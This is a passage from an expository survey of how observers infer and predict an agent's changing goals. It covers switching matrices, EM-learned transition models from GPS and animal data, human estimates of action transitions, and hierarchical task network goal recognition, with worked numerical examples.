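If the probability that the agent changes its goal at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), the chance of no change in 100 steps is 1 in 101. With a constant switching probability of 0.1, it is about 1 in 38,000. An observer using the 1/(*t* + 1) rule is therefore much more willing to conclude that the agent has had a single goal, but can still recognise a change if the evidence is strong enough.

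The rule's weakness is that *t* counts from when the observer started watching. Having her friend behind her for an hour doesn't make the walker any less likely to change her mind.

Orseau and colleagues studied when it makes sense to describe a moving object as having goals, rather than as a "device" that reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. In one test, they steered a triangle through a small maze towards one balloon, then turned it towards another before it arrived. They scored each explanation by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. An agent that could change goals scored 30.3, a device 64.5, and an agent with one fixed goal 92.1. Somebody who didn't allow for changes would have concluded that the triangle had no goal. The researchers designed this single path to include a change, but the same mistake could easily happen with a person running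 several errands.

### How people interpret a change of direction

Baker and colleagues' maze experiments also tested whether people allow for changing goals. In the first experiment, people judged an alien's current goal by picking the most likely of three possible goals, then rating the other two against it on a nine-point scale. In the second, a different group of 16 people judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on its path.

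Besides the single-goal and changing-goal models, the researchers tried two others. One keeps the single goal but adds a possible subgoal, a place the alien must pass through on its way. The other is a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move and assumes that the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards.

| Model | Correlation, present goal | Correlation, past goal |
|---|---|---|
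| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Single goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model for judgments of the present goal, mainly because most of the animations were easy. When an alien walks straight to a goal, its latest move and its whole path point to the same place.

The informative animations had a gap in the wall, so going round the wall was evidence against goal B. By the tenth step of such a detour, the alien's latest moves were equally consistent with A and B, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic's ratings for A and B were almost equal because it kept no record of the detour.

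At the eleventh step, some of these aliens turned clearly towards B, and people immediately switched their guesses to B. The single-goal model still favoured A, because one step couldn't outweigh all the earlier evidence, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B. Only the changing-goal model matched people's guesses at both steps. It used the whole path while the latest moves were ambiguous, and gave less weight to the early part once there was good evidence of a change.

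The second experiment separated the models more clearly. To see why, return to the example with a switching probability of 0.25. After the first step towards B, the observer can also reconsider what the agent wanted *before* that step. There are four possibilities:

| Goal before the step | Goal now | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.36 |
| A | B | 0.47 |
| B | B | 0.16 |
| B | A | 0.01 |

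The agent probably wants B now (0.63), but it probably wanted A a moment ago (0.83). An observer who assumes the goal never changes has to give A the same probability, 0.69, at both times.

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier account of this work, gives the calculation for a path of any length. For each point on the path, the observer multiplies the probability of a goal given the moves up to that point by the probability of all the later moves given that goal. The single-goal and subgoal models did so badly in the second experiment because they make the same prediction for every point on a path, while people's answers varied from point to point.

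The experiments provide less evidence about how often people expect goals to change. In the 2009 paper, the best-fitting switching parameter was 0.25 for present goals and 0.65 for past ones, where 1 means choosing a goal afresh after every move. Baker and colleagues suggest that being asked about past goals may have made people more likely to consider changes. The estimate for present goals is also imprecise. In the 2007 analysis, with β = 2, the correlation for present goals was 0.98 when the chance of a switch was 0.10 or 0.25, and still 0.96 when the model picked a new goal at random at every step.

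A model that matches people's judgments better doesn't necessarily explain the agent's behaviour better. In the first experiment, the heuristic matched people's judgments far better than the single-goal model did, but it assigned a slightly lower probability to the agent's paths. The changing-goal model did best on both measures.

In the first experiment, every animation paused before the alien had reached a goal, so any change of goal that people inferred was a change of mind. Participants did not have to predict what an alien would do after reaching its goal. In a third experiment, in which people predicted an agent's future actions from its earlier ones, the subgoal model fitted best.

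### From a switching matrix to a next goal

A switching matrix gives the probability of each goal one step from now, and the most likely is usually the current goal. But an observer wants to know which goal the agent will switch to, however long the current one lasts.

Suppose that an agent with goal A keeps it with probability 0.9 at each step, switches to B with probability 0.08, and switches to C with probability 0.02. It could switch to B immediately, or stay with A for one step and then switch, or stay for two, and so on. The total probability that B comes next is

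0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.9² × 0.08 + … = 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8

The same sum for C gives 0.2. In general, the observer divides each off-diagonal entry by the total chance of leaving the present goal:

**P(next = *j* | current = *i*) = M(*j* | *i*) / (1 − M(*i* | *i*)), for *j* ≠ *i***

These are the succession probabilities. They can serve as T in the next-goal formula if every switch in the matrix is a completion. Otherwise they mix completed goals with abandoned ones. Suppose a quarter of the time the walker gives up on the café because of the queue and goes to the library. When she gets her coffee, she goes to the office with probability 0.6 and home with probability 0.4. The succession probabilities are then 0.45 for the office, 0.30 for home and 0.25 for the library. If the friend can see her drinking coffee, he should use 0.6 and 0.4, because the queue can no longer put her off.

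The conversion also loses repeated goals. If a chess player finishes a game and starts another, the matrix records only that he still wants to win at chess.

An even matrix, such as the one that Panagopoulos and colleagues use, gives each of the other goals a succession probability of 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of goals. Putting this into the next-goal formula gives

P(next = *j* | path) = (1 − P(current = *j* | path)) / (*N* − 1)

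The less likely a goal is now, the more likely it is to come next, and nothing else affects the prediction. In the town example, the café, library and gym have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If she is equally likely to go to either of the other two places afterwards, the formula gives next-goal probabilities of 0.275 for the café, 0.325 for the library and 0.40 for the gym. The gym ranks highest only because the friend is fairly sure she isn't going there now.

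An even matrix can still help track the current goal. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested theirs with four experienced operators, who each drove a simulated robot through four scenarios five times. When the operators drove to a single goal behind obstacles, the method identified the goal correctly 94% of the time. When they switched goals midway, it was right 85% of the time.

In the third scenario, the operators always visited *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and accuracy fell to 68%. The researchers attributed this mainly to the layout, because the robot started out facing *b* while the operator was heading for *a*. But the matrix also left out the fixed order. It made *b* and *c* equally likely once the robot reached *a*, while an observer who knew the order could have expected *b* before the robot moved again.

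In the fourth scenario, the operators visited two goals picked at random from five, so there was no order to learn and a uniform transition matrix was appropriate. Accuracy was 65%, rising to 96% when operators could click on a map to show where they were going. The same option raised accuracy in the third scenario to 91%.

### When a goal ends

With a fixed switching matrix, the agent is equally likely to drop its goal at every step, wherever it is. This models changes of mind tolerably but handles completed goals poorly. Suppose the walker is ten steps from the café and the switching probability is 0.1. The chance that she still wants the café when she gets there is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is too low. Once she has had her coffee, there is still a 0.9 chance that she wants the café at the next step, even though she has already achieved that goal.

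The planning models behind inverse planning have a similar gap. In the 2007 version, an agent that reaches its goal incurs no further penalties while it stays there. It has no reason to leave, so the model needs another mechanism to start the next goal.

One remedy is to make the chance of ending a goal depend on the state. Let *e*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that goal *i* ends in state *s*. If we ignore changes of mind, it is 1 where the goal is complete and 0 everywhere else. The first part of the update becomes

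**spread(*j*) = *b*(*j*) × (1 − *e*ⱼ(*s*)) + Σᵢ *b*(*i*) × *e*ᵢ(*s*) × T(*j* | *i*)**

The first term covers an agent that already had goal *j* and hasn't finished it. The second covers an agent that has just completed another goal and taken up *j*. T now applies only when a goal ends, as its definition requires. The observer can also add a small chance that the agent abandons a goal before completing it, with a separate matrix for which goal comes next.

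Suppose the friend sees the woman come out of the café. He is 90% sure that coffee was her goal and gives a 10% chance that she was only sheltering from the rain on her way to the library. If coffee was her goal, she has now completed it, so he applies T to that 90%. This gives 0.54 for the office and 0.36 for home, while the library stays at 0.10. If she then walks towards the library, he can raise the library's probability in the usual way.

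The state has to include whatever completes the goal. Being at the café door isn't enough, because she may walk past it. If the friend can see only where she is, he may have to judge whether she has completed the goal from how long she stays.

If the chance of leaving a goal is the same at every step, durations follow a geometric distribution, in which the most likely duration is always one step. Many activities don't follow this pattern. Suppose the woman's gym sessions last 50 to 70 minutes. A geometric distribution with a mean of 60 minutes gives her the same 1 in 60 chance of leaving in the second minute as in the sixty-ninth, if she is still there.

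A semi-Markov model replaces the constant chance of leaving with a separate distribution of durations for each goal. When a goal ends, the next one comes from T as before. The probability that she leaves depends on how long she has been there. It is zero for the first 50 minutes, then rises until it is certain by minute 70. The friend can predict where she will go and roughly when, but he must track every combination of goal and elapsed time. With three goals and durations of up to 120 minutes, that is 360 combinations instead of three.

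An observer can use both elapsed time and the agent's state to predict when a goal will end. Elapsed time is most useful while the agent is staying somewhere. While the agent is walking, the distance left is usually a better guide to when it will arrive, so making the goal's ending depend on the agent's state works better.

*Policy recognition in the abstract hidden Markov model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) models behaviour as a hierarchy of policies whose endings depend on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state. Policies at the bottom of the hierarchy handle simple tasks, such as walking to the café. Higher policies, such as spending a lunch break, choose among those below them. The higher policy chooses the next one only when the current one reaches one of its end states. How long each policy lasts therefore depends on the world it acts in, so a closed bridge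 makes the walk to the café longer without changing the lunch-break policy.

The hierarchy also lets the next goal depend on more than the current one. If the woman usually goes to the office after a lunchtime coffee but home after an evening one, a single T averages the two. With a higher level, the friend can infer which kind of outing this is and use the probabilities for it. As Baker and colleagues point out, the model needs the action probabilities for the lowest policies in advance, although inverse planning could calculate them for simple journeys.

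### Tracking a target that keeps changing its goal

Yin and colleagues tested how much it helps an observer to allow for changes when there are many possible goals. They simulated 500 paths across a map with obstacles and 45 candidate goals. Every 30 to 100 steps, the target picked a new goal at random and became more or less efficient, so the observer had to track both the goal and the efficiency.

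| Method | Average probability of the true goal | Accuracy of predicted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed rationality | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed goal, estimated rationality | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Changing goal, fixed rationality | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Changing goal, estimated rationality | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Accuracy here is how often the target was in the map cell with the highest predicted probability, averaged over the next 20 steps.

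Nearly all the improvement came from letting the goal change. Estimating rationality didn't help identify the goal when the method treated the goal as fixed, because the method couldn't tell a new goal from careless movement. Once the goal could change, estimating rationality helped a little. The average probability of 0.34 for the true goal is well above the 0.02 or so that an observer who ignored the path would give it. The steps just after each change lower this average, because there is hardly any evidence for the new goal yet.

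In the simulation, the target never changed its goal within 30 steps of the last change and always changed it by the hundredth. The method instead used the same small chance of a change at every step, which implies geometric durations. The method still roughly doubled the probability of the true goal, so a crude model of duration can be good enough for tracking.

However, better tracking of the current goal couldn't have improved predictions of the next one in this test, because the target picked each new goal at random. Even an observer certain of the current goal would have had only about a 1 in 45 chance of naming the next.

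## Learning which goal follows which from past behaviour

In that simulation the target picked each new goal at random, so no record of its past could have helped. People are more regular. If an observer knows which goals somebody has completed, and in what order, the simplest way to estimate the goal transition model T is to count. Let *n*(*i*) be the number of times the person completed goal *i* and went on to another, and let *n*(*i* → *j*) be the number of times that other goal was *j*. Then

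**T(*j* | *i*) ≈ *n*(*i* → *j*) / *n*(*i*)**

Suppose the friend has notes on ten occasions when the woman left the café. She went to the office six times and home four times, which gives the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 used so far. This calculation is simple, but it requires a list of completed goals, which is hard to get from a record of someone's movements.

### From GPS readings to counts

Ashbrook and Starner, in *Using GPS to Learn Significant Locations and Predict Movement Across Multiple Users*, began with one person in Atlanta who carried a GPS receiver for four months in 2001. GPS signals don't reach indoors, so they treated any gap of ten minutes or more in the data as a stop. Readings taken at the same spot can differ by up to 15 metres, so they grouped nearby stops. Their program drew a circle with a half-mile radius around one stop, moved its centre to the average position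 of the stops inside it, and repeated this until the circle stayed still, then treated all the stops inside as one location. This produced a list of locations in the order the person had visited them, which could be used to count how often one location followed another.

Ashbrook and Starner chose ten minutes by judgment, after plotting the number of stops against the length of the gap and finding no natural cut-off. Krumm and Horvitz ended a trip after a five-minute gap. A parent dropping a child off at school may stop for less time than either rule requires. The record then shows home → work instead of home → school → work, so one missed stop removes two real transitions and adds a false one. Krumm and Horvitz also discarded trips shorter than a kilometre. This was fine for their purpose, since they needed only a tally of destinations, but it would break the sequence for anyone counting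 which destination follows which.

The person in Atlanta left home 20 times in the data and went to the same office building on 14 of them, so the estimate of T(office | home) is 0.7. People normally leave home more than 20 times in four months, so the record probably lacks many stops there. Even with a complete record, a standard 95% interval for the true probability would run from about 0.48 to 0.85. The person made only three trips from the Department of Veterans Affairs, one of them to the office building. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.06 to 0.79, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. Ashbrook and Starner advised against using that location for prediction.

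They repeated the study with a group who had just moved to Zürich, five of whom produced usable data over up to seven months. For one of them, the program found 215 visits to 18 locations. This person left the university building 61 times and went home 25 of those times (41%). Ashbrook and Starner compared this with a chance figure of 0.65%, which makes the habit look stronger than it is because it is the probability of picking the whole path at random. An observer who knows that the person is at the university and guesses randomly among the 17 other places would be right about 6% of the time, which is still well below 41%.

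Several of the 18 locations were tram stops, probably because the receivers lost their signal there. A tram stop is nobody's goal, so a model trained on this list would often correctly predict where the person stops next without predicting where the person is trying to go.

### When the observer didn't see the goal

Counting a transition requires knowing both the goal completed and the goal that followed. Suppose the friend loses sight of the woman at the corner, when he gives the café, library and gym probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 of being her current goal. Later he finds her at home. If home was her very next goal, she made one transition into it, but he doesn't know which of the three goals it was from.

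He can divide that transition among the three places. Each gets a share in proportion to the probability that she was going there, multiplied by the probability that she would go home afterwards:

| Current goal | Probability at the corner | Home next | Product | Share of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.26 |
| Library | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.45 |
| Gym | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.29 |
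| Total | 1 | | 0.695 | 1 |

This applies Bayes' rule again. Finding her at home makes the café less likely to be her next goal, because she often goes from home to the office.

The friend adds these fractional counts to his notes. He had 4 trips home out of 10 departures from the café and now has 4.26 out of 10.26, so T(home | café) rises from 0.400 to 0.415. If he had 9 out of 10 for the library, he now has 9.45 out of 10.45, and that estimate rises from 0.900 to 0.904. With the new estimates, the transition divides slightly differently, into 0.27, 0.45 and 0.28. He adds these new fractions to his original counts and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation, or EM. After each round, the whole record is at least as probable under the new estimates as under the old ones, but the final estimates may not be the best ones, so it helps to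 try several starting guesses.

In a longer record, the observer may be unsure of every goal. The fractional count for a transition from *i* to *j* is then

count(*i* → *j*) ∝ *b*(*i*) × T(*j* | *i*) × *L*(*j*)

where *b*(*i*) is the probability of goal *i* given everything up to the transition, and *L*(*j*) is the probability of everything observed afterwards if the next goal was *j*. In the table, *L* is 1 for home and 0 for the office.

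Fractional counts are not always enough to identify the right transition model. Suppose the friend loses sight of her at the same corner every day, always with the same three probabilities for where she is headed, and she turns up at home on 69.5% of days. The transition model in the table fits this perfectly, but so does a model in which she goes home with probability 0.695 whichever place she has been to. He can't tell which is right, however many such days he observes. He needs some days when he sees where she went, or at least days when his probabilities at the corner are different.

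### Learning a traveller's routine without labels

Liao, Fox and Kautz (2004), in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines*, presented a model that predicts a traveller's goal and detects unfamiliar behaviour, such as taking the wrong bus. A fuller account under the same title, by Liao, Patterson and colleagues, describes how to learn the transition model T from unlabelled GPS data.

The lowest level of their model represents the person's position on the street map, speed and means of transport. Higher levels represent the current leg of the journey, such as the bus ride from one stop to another, and the goal that the leg serves. The goal can change only when the person completes a leg that ends at the goal. The model then draws the next goal from T.

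Learning takes two rounds of EM. The first finds where the person spends a long time, indoors or out, and where they switch between walking, driving and taking the bus. The second estimates T, along with the usual legs for each goal and the usual turns on each leg. In both rounds, the program goes through the record forwards and backwards and combines the results into fractional counts. It also adds small artificial counts so that a transition missing from the record doesn't get zero probability.

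Liao and colleagues trained their model on 30 days of data from one person and tested it on the next 30. The model found six main goals. For comparison, they trained a model like Ashbrook and Starner's, which predicts each goal from the previous two and ignores the journey itself.

| Share of trip seen | Hierarchical model | Last two goals, no path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.69 |
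| Half | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Three quarters | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The figures are the share of trips for which the model predicted the right goal. At the start of a trip there is no path to observe, so the 0.66 comes from T alone. This result directly tests next-goal prediction when the observer knows the goal just completed, although it covers only one person with a small set of regular destinations. Using one more past goal raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and observing a quarter of the trip raised it by nine.

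### What the last goal leaves out

T predicts the next goal from the current goal alone. This is the Markov assumption, and a model based on it is a first-order chain. A second-order chain uses the last two goals, and so on.

A first-order chain can miss the effect of earlier stops, as it does in the Atlanta data. On 16 of the 20 occasions when the person left home, they had come there from the office building, and 13 times they went back to it. On the other four, they went to the office only once. The chain's estimate of 0.7 for going from home to the office is therefore a weighted average of 0.81 and 0.25, though four trips are too few to make much of.

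The usual way to restore the Markov assumption is to enlarge the state. "At home, having come from the office" and "at home, having come from elsewhere" become two different states, each with its own row in T. The chain is first-order again, and the next-goal formula and EM work as before. An observer can add the time of day or the day of the week in the same way.

The most important thing to add to the state is often the list of errands already done. Suppose that on Saturdays the woman goes to the bank, the baker and the chemist, in any order with equal probability, and then home. Whichever shop she is in, it is equally likely to be her first, second or third, so a first-order chain gives home and each of the other two shops a probability of one third. If the friend simulated her Saturdays with this chain, the woman would visit each shop exactly once and then go home in only 2 out of 27.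 In the rest, she would go home early or return to a shop she had already visited. If the state includes the completed errands, she visits each shop once and then goes home in every simulation.

Including past goals in the state requires more data. With three errands there are 12 combinations of where she is and what she has done, and with ten there are 5,120. The number of possible histories grows similarly fast as they get longer. The person in Zürich had 18 locations, so there are 306 possible pairs of consecutive locations, more than the 215 visits in the record. People are regular enough that most pairs never occur, but there are still quickly fewer observations behind each prediction. Along that person's most common path, the number fell from 61 in the first-order chain to 25, 17 and 12 in the second-, third- and fourth-order chains.

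A longer memory will also always appear to help if the observer tests the chain on the same data used to count transitions. With a long enough history, every situation in the record is unique, so the chain reproduces the record perfectly. Ashbrook and Starner reported frequencies from the record itself, so their increase from 0.70 to 0.81 doesn't show that a second-order chain would predict new trips better. Liao and colleagues tested their model on later trips, which is much stronger evidence, and found a small gain.

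Tracking only the relevant fact about the past takes fewer states than tracking the whole history. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, simulated an agent that heads for a corner of a small grid and becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. After *c* barriers, the chance of switching goals is 0.15*c*, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the count returns to zero after a switch. No fixed window of past moves is sure to contain all the barriers, but an observer who knew the rule could count them using only 14 states, two goals with seven levels of frustration each. The observer usually doesn't know the rule, so Sheng and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes the record one step at a time and learns its own summary of the past.

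### Learning the goals and the transitions together

So far the observer has had a list of goals, or at least of places where someone stopped. With animals, the observer may not have even that. A mouse crossing a maze may be looking for water, going home or just exploring, and it may pass the same point in all three cases.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. It represents these wants as a reward function, which assigns a value to each state or action, and looks for the function that best explains the behaviour. Ordinary versions assume that one reward function explains everything the agent does. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) model an animal that switches between several. Their method, SWIRL, also uses EM, but it learns the goals as well as the transitions. It starts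 from a guess at each reward function and at the switching probabilities, estimates which reward function the animal was probably following at each moment, refits the reward functions and switching probabilities to match, and repeats.

In SWIRL, the chance that an animal switches goals also depends on where it is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water probably wants something else next, whereas one that has been away for a while may be thirsty again.

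Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 points. One point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The data were 238 stretches of 500 steps each. A model with three reward functions fitted best, and the researchers named the functions "water", "home" and "explore". SWIRL was not given the location of the water or the entrance, but in records it hadn't been trained on, visits to the water came near the end of the stretches it had labelled "water", which is good evidence that the label is meaningful. Simpler versions, without location-dependent switching or any memory of the previous location, switched rapidly between goals and labelled some stretches "water" in which the mouse never reached it.

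The goals still overlap. In "explore" mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is 0.7 for reaching the water, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. This makes sense for a mouse that can't drink again for 90 seconds, but some trips to the water therefore count as exploring. The transition probabilities depend on where the method sets the boundaries between goals.

Models with a memory of three or four locations fitted the mice's behaviour better than those with a memory of two. SWIRL includes this memory by enlarging the state. Two locations already give 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations, although most can't occur because a mouse moves only between neighbouring points. Sheng and colleagues' recurrent network had a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data from the same mice, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the two models gave the mouse's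 actual moves typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48.

That comparison may make the network look better than it is. According to the paper, the network's input at each step of the maze includes the action the mouse took, and the score measures how well the model explains that same action. SWIRL does not have this advantage. In the frustration test, where memory certainly matters, a first-order chain came close to the network's score for predicting moves, but was less accurate at recovering the agent's reward for giving up. As with people's next actions, a good score for predicting single moves is little evidence that a model can predict the next goal.

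### What people already know about transitions

Even without records, the friend may have a fair idea of what people do after the gym. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, Thornton and Tamir (2021) tested how accurate such ideas are. They estimated real transition frequencies from film scripts, wikiHow instructions, annotated video clips and the American Time Use Survey, in which people list everything they did the day before. They used the survey twice, once with broad categories of activity and once with narrow ones. In five studies with 116 to 156 participants each, they asked people to estimate, from 0% to 100%, how likely one action is to follow another, such as how likely somebody who is stretching is to start running next.

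The average ratings had rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.38 with the real frequencies in the four studies where the researchers could calculate this. Because the data were noisy, even perfect knowledge would have produced correlations of only 0.64 to 0.86, so the average ratings reached roughly half of the possible correlation. Individuals did worse, with mean correlations of 0.13 to 0.20. The friend would therefore do better to ask several people what usually follows a trip to the gym than to rely on his own hunch. Thornton and Tamir also cite earlier work in which people judged transitions between emotions very accurately.

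People knew much more about which actions go together than about which comes first. The correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.43 for how often two actions occur next to each other, in either order. They fell to between 0.09 and 0.20 for the difference between the two orders, and the lowest, from the video clips, could have been chance. This is a serious weakness for next-goal prediction. Shopping and cooking go together, but somebody who is already cooking has usually finished shopping, so shopping is unlikely to be their next goal.

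A rank correlation also ignores the size of the numbers. A person who rates one transition at 80% and another at 60% gets full credit even if the true figures are 8% and 2%. Some of the transitions also link different people's actions, because the researchers counted verbs from one line of a film script to the next, regardless of who was acting. In the time-use survey, which is closest to the friend's problem, the average ratings correlated at 0.34 with the real frequencies for both broad and narrow categories. Ratings like these can give T a starting point, but the observer should expect to correct it.

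### Borrowing from other people

Other people's records can also provide a starting point. Krumm and Horvitz had an average of about 43 trips per driver, while a transition model for just ten places needs 90 probabilities. They counted each driver's past destinations, regardless of what the driver had done before each trip, instead of attempting a transition model. They supplemented these counts with information from all 169 drivers, such as the kinds of land where trips tend to end.

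A simple way to combine the two sources is to treat the group's average as if it were a few extra observations of the individual:

T(*j* | *i*) ≈ [*n*(*i* → *j*) + *k* × G(*j* | *i*)] / [*n*(*i*) + *k*]

G is the group's transition model, and *k* is the number of observations it counts as. Suppose 30% of the town's café customers go to an office next, and the friend has seen one new customer leave five times, always for the office. Counting alone gives a probability of 1.0 that the customer will go to the office next. With *k* = 5, the estimate is 0.65. After 50 departures, 45 of them to the office, it is 0.85, and the town's average has little effect. *k* should be larger when people differ less from each other. The same formula can combine a second-order chain with a first-order one, so that the observer relies on longer histories only where there are enough of them.

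To predict one person's next goal from other people's records, the observer must first match up their goals. Neighbours have different homes, so the records have to label places as "home" and "work" instead of giving addresses. Ashbrook and Starner suggested starting one person's model from the data of somebody who visits several of the same places, but they didn't test this. The people in their Zürich group would have suited the idea unusually well, since they had moved there together and all worked in one building.

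Pooling can also make choices appear to depend on history when they don't. Suppose half the café's customers always go to the office afterwards and the other half always go home. The pooled data give each destination a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for every customer. Where a customer went after their previous visit perfectly predicts where they will go after this one, but only because it identifies which group they belong to. A separate T for each group would make the same predictions with less data than a model that uses a longer history.

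### When habits change

Predictions from counts are also reliable only while the person's habits stay the same. Ashbrook and Starner gave the example of a student whose timetable changes after a sixteen-week semester. Because their model weights every past trip equally, it might take all of the next semester to reflect the new timetable.

Suppose the friend has seen the woman leave the café 100 times, 60 times for the office and 40 times for home, evenly mixed over time. Then she starts working from home and never goes to the office again. If he weights all his observations equally, he must see her go home 21 more times before he predicts home. If he has instead multiplied all his old counts by 0.9 each time he added a new one, from the start, he needs to see it only about two more times.

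Discounting makes his estimates less accurate when her habits haven't changed. A single unusual trip home now raises his estimate for home from 0.40 to 0.46. His estimates will typically be off by about 0.11, compared with 0.05 if he gave all 100 visits equal weight. Discounting also loses what he learned about habits that will return. If she works from home only in August, he would do better to keep two transition models and infer which one applies.

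Even a lasting change in the counts may not reflect a change in what the woman wants. When a simulated pedestrian stops going to a favourite place, the neural network of Doering and colleagues can treat this as a sign that the pedestrian believes the place is closed. A friend who only discounts old visits will gradually stop expecting the woman at the library. But if he realises that she wrongly thinks the library is closed for repairs, he can expect her back once she learns it's open.

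## Predicting the next goal from tasks, preferences and needs

A friend who works out that the woman wrongly thinks the library is closed is asking why she goes where she goes, rather than counting her past visits. He can use the reasons to build the goal transition model T even if he has no record of which goal followed which. The larger task she is busy with limits what she can do next. Her preferences and the distances involved make some of the remaining goals more attractive than others, and hunger, closing times and emergencies change how attractive they are.

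### Goals as steps in a larger task

A subgoal is a goal the agent pursues as a step towards a further goal. For example, buying wrapping paper is a subgoal of sending somebody a present. The steps of a task often have a partly fixed order. The agent can't post the parcel, for instance, until she has something to put in it.

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, is a formal description of such tasks. It contains primitive tasks, which the agent can carry out directly, such as picking up an onion, and compound tasks, such as making soup. Each compound task has one or more methods. A method breaks the task into smaller ones and specifies which of them must come before others. Applying methods repeatedly leaves only primitive tasks, which the agent may carry out in any order that respects these constraints, as long as each action is possible when its turn comes.

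Suppose the friend thinks it equally likely that the woman is posting a present to her niece or getting ready for a birthday party. To post a present, she must visit the toyshop and the stationer's, in either order, and then the post office. For the party, she must visit the toyshop, the stationer's and the wine shop, in any order, before going to it. Assume she chooses at random among the steps open to her.

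He sees her come out of the toyshop. Going there was one of two possible first steps towards posting a present and one of three towards the party, so the likelihoods are 1/2 and 1/3. The posterior is 0.6 for posting and 0.4 for the party.

| Larger task | Posterior | Stationer's next | Wine shop next | Post office next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a present | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birthday party | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
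| Weighted total | 1 | **0.8** | **0.2** | **0** |

The post office has probability zero because she has no wrapping paper yet, even though it belongs to the more likely task. If she goes to the stationer's, the posterior moves to 0.75 and 0.25, so her next goal is the post office with probability 0.75 and the wine shop with probability 0.25.

In general,

**P(next = *j* | history) = Σₖ P(task = *k* | history) × P(next = *j* | task *k*, steps done so far)**

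where the history is the list of steps she has completed. This has the same form as the next-goal formula, with a sum over tasks in place of current goals. The friend needed no counts at all, and the calculation would be the same if she had never posted a present in her life. But it stops working once the task is finished. The network contains nothing about what she does after the post office.

### Recognising the larger task

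Calculating the posterior over tasks is usually the hard part. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, calculate it from an HTN. They assume the agent picks a method for each compound task by a softmax over the methods' costs, then chooses at random among the available actions, as in the example. The observer sees some or all of the actions up to an unknown point in the plan.

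An earlier HTN recogniser, by Höller and colleagues, returns a single task that could explain the observations. This can go wrong when a task has an easier method. Suppose the woman can make soup from a tin or from scratch, and stew only from scratch. She is chopping onions. Soup from scratch takes less work than stew, so a recogniser that selects the explanation with the least work returns soup, even though she could have opened a tin if she wanted soup. For each task, Zhang and colleagues compare the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall. This lowers the probability of soup, because opening a tin would have been easier, but not that of stew, which has to be made from scratch.

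They tested both methods on a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 menus. The figures below are percentages of problems in which the recogniser was given every action up to a certain point.

| Share of plan seen | Höller and colleagues, only answer correct | Zhang and colleagues, first choice correct | True menu in their top three | True menu among their candidates |
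|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 10.5 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| 40% | 32.6 | 44.0 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| 60% | 80.9 | 75.5 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| 80% | 91.5 | 80.3 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the top-three figures, but the older recogniser gives only one answer, so it should be compared with the new method's first choice. On that measure, the new method is more accurate early in the plan and less accurate later. The researchers attribute the later result to the test plans, which came from planners that search for the lowest-cost plan, while their model doesn't assume that the agent does this. When they replaced their model with a simpler one based only on plan cost, first-choice accuracy at 80% rose to 91.3%, almost the same as the older method's.

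For predicting the next step, the last column matters more. To save time, the method finds at most five candidate menus and divides all the probability among them. After a fifth of the plan, the true menu is among the candidates in only 22% of problems, so the posterior is far too confident. This may hurt predictions of the next step less than predictions of the menu, because many menus share long sequences of early steps. If they all need chopped onions, for example, it is easy to predict that the cook will chop onions without knowing the menu. Zhang and colleagues scored only the menu predictions, so their results don't show whether next-step predictions suffer less.

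They also looked at actions that don't belong to the task, by inserting one stray action into a plan for spaghetti carbonara. When the action was adding milk to a second pot, the older recogniser's explanation was that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. An observer who believed this would expect the remaining steps of the pudding. When the action was adding spaghetti to a third pot, the recogniser returned no explanation. In the new framework, a stray action lowers a task's probability without ruling the task out, but the researchers had no planner that could handle such actions, so this result remains theoretical.

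### Predictions at several levels

*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* applies a similar hierarchy to people's everyday activities, but uses a neural network instead of a planner. Its four levels run from single actions through activities and immediate intentions to the overall intention. The dataset contains 15,002 episodes.

Before training anything, the researchers measured how much the previous item helps in predicting the next one. They counted a prediction as correct if the true item was among the five most likely. Compared with using overall frequencies alone, knowing the previous item raised accuracy by 38.7 percentage points for actions, 23.2 for activities and 31.3 for immediate intentions. So a transition model is useful well above the level of single movements. But order hardly matters at the top of the hierarchy, where shuffling the parts of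 an episode made almost no difference to recognising its overall intention.

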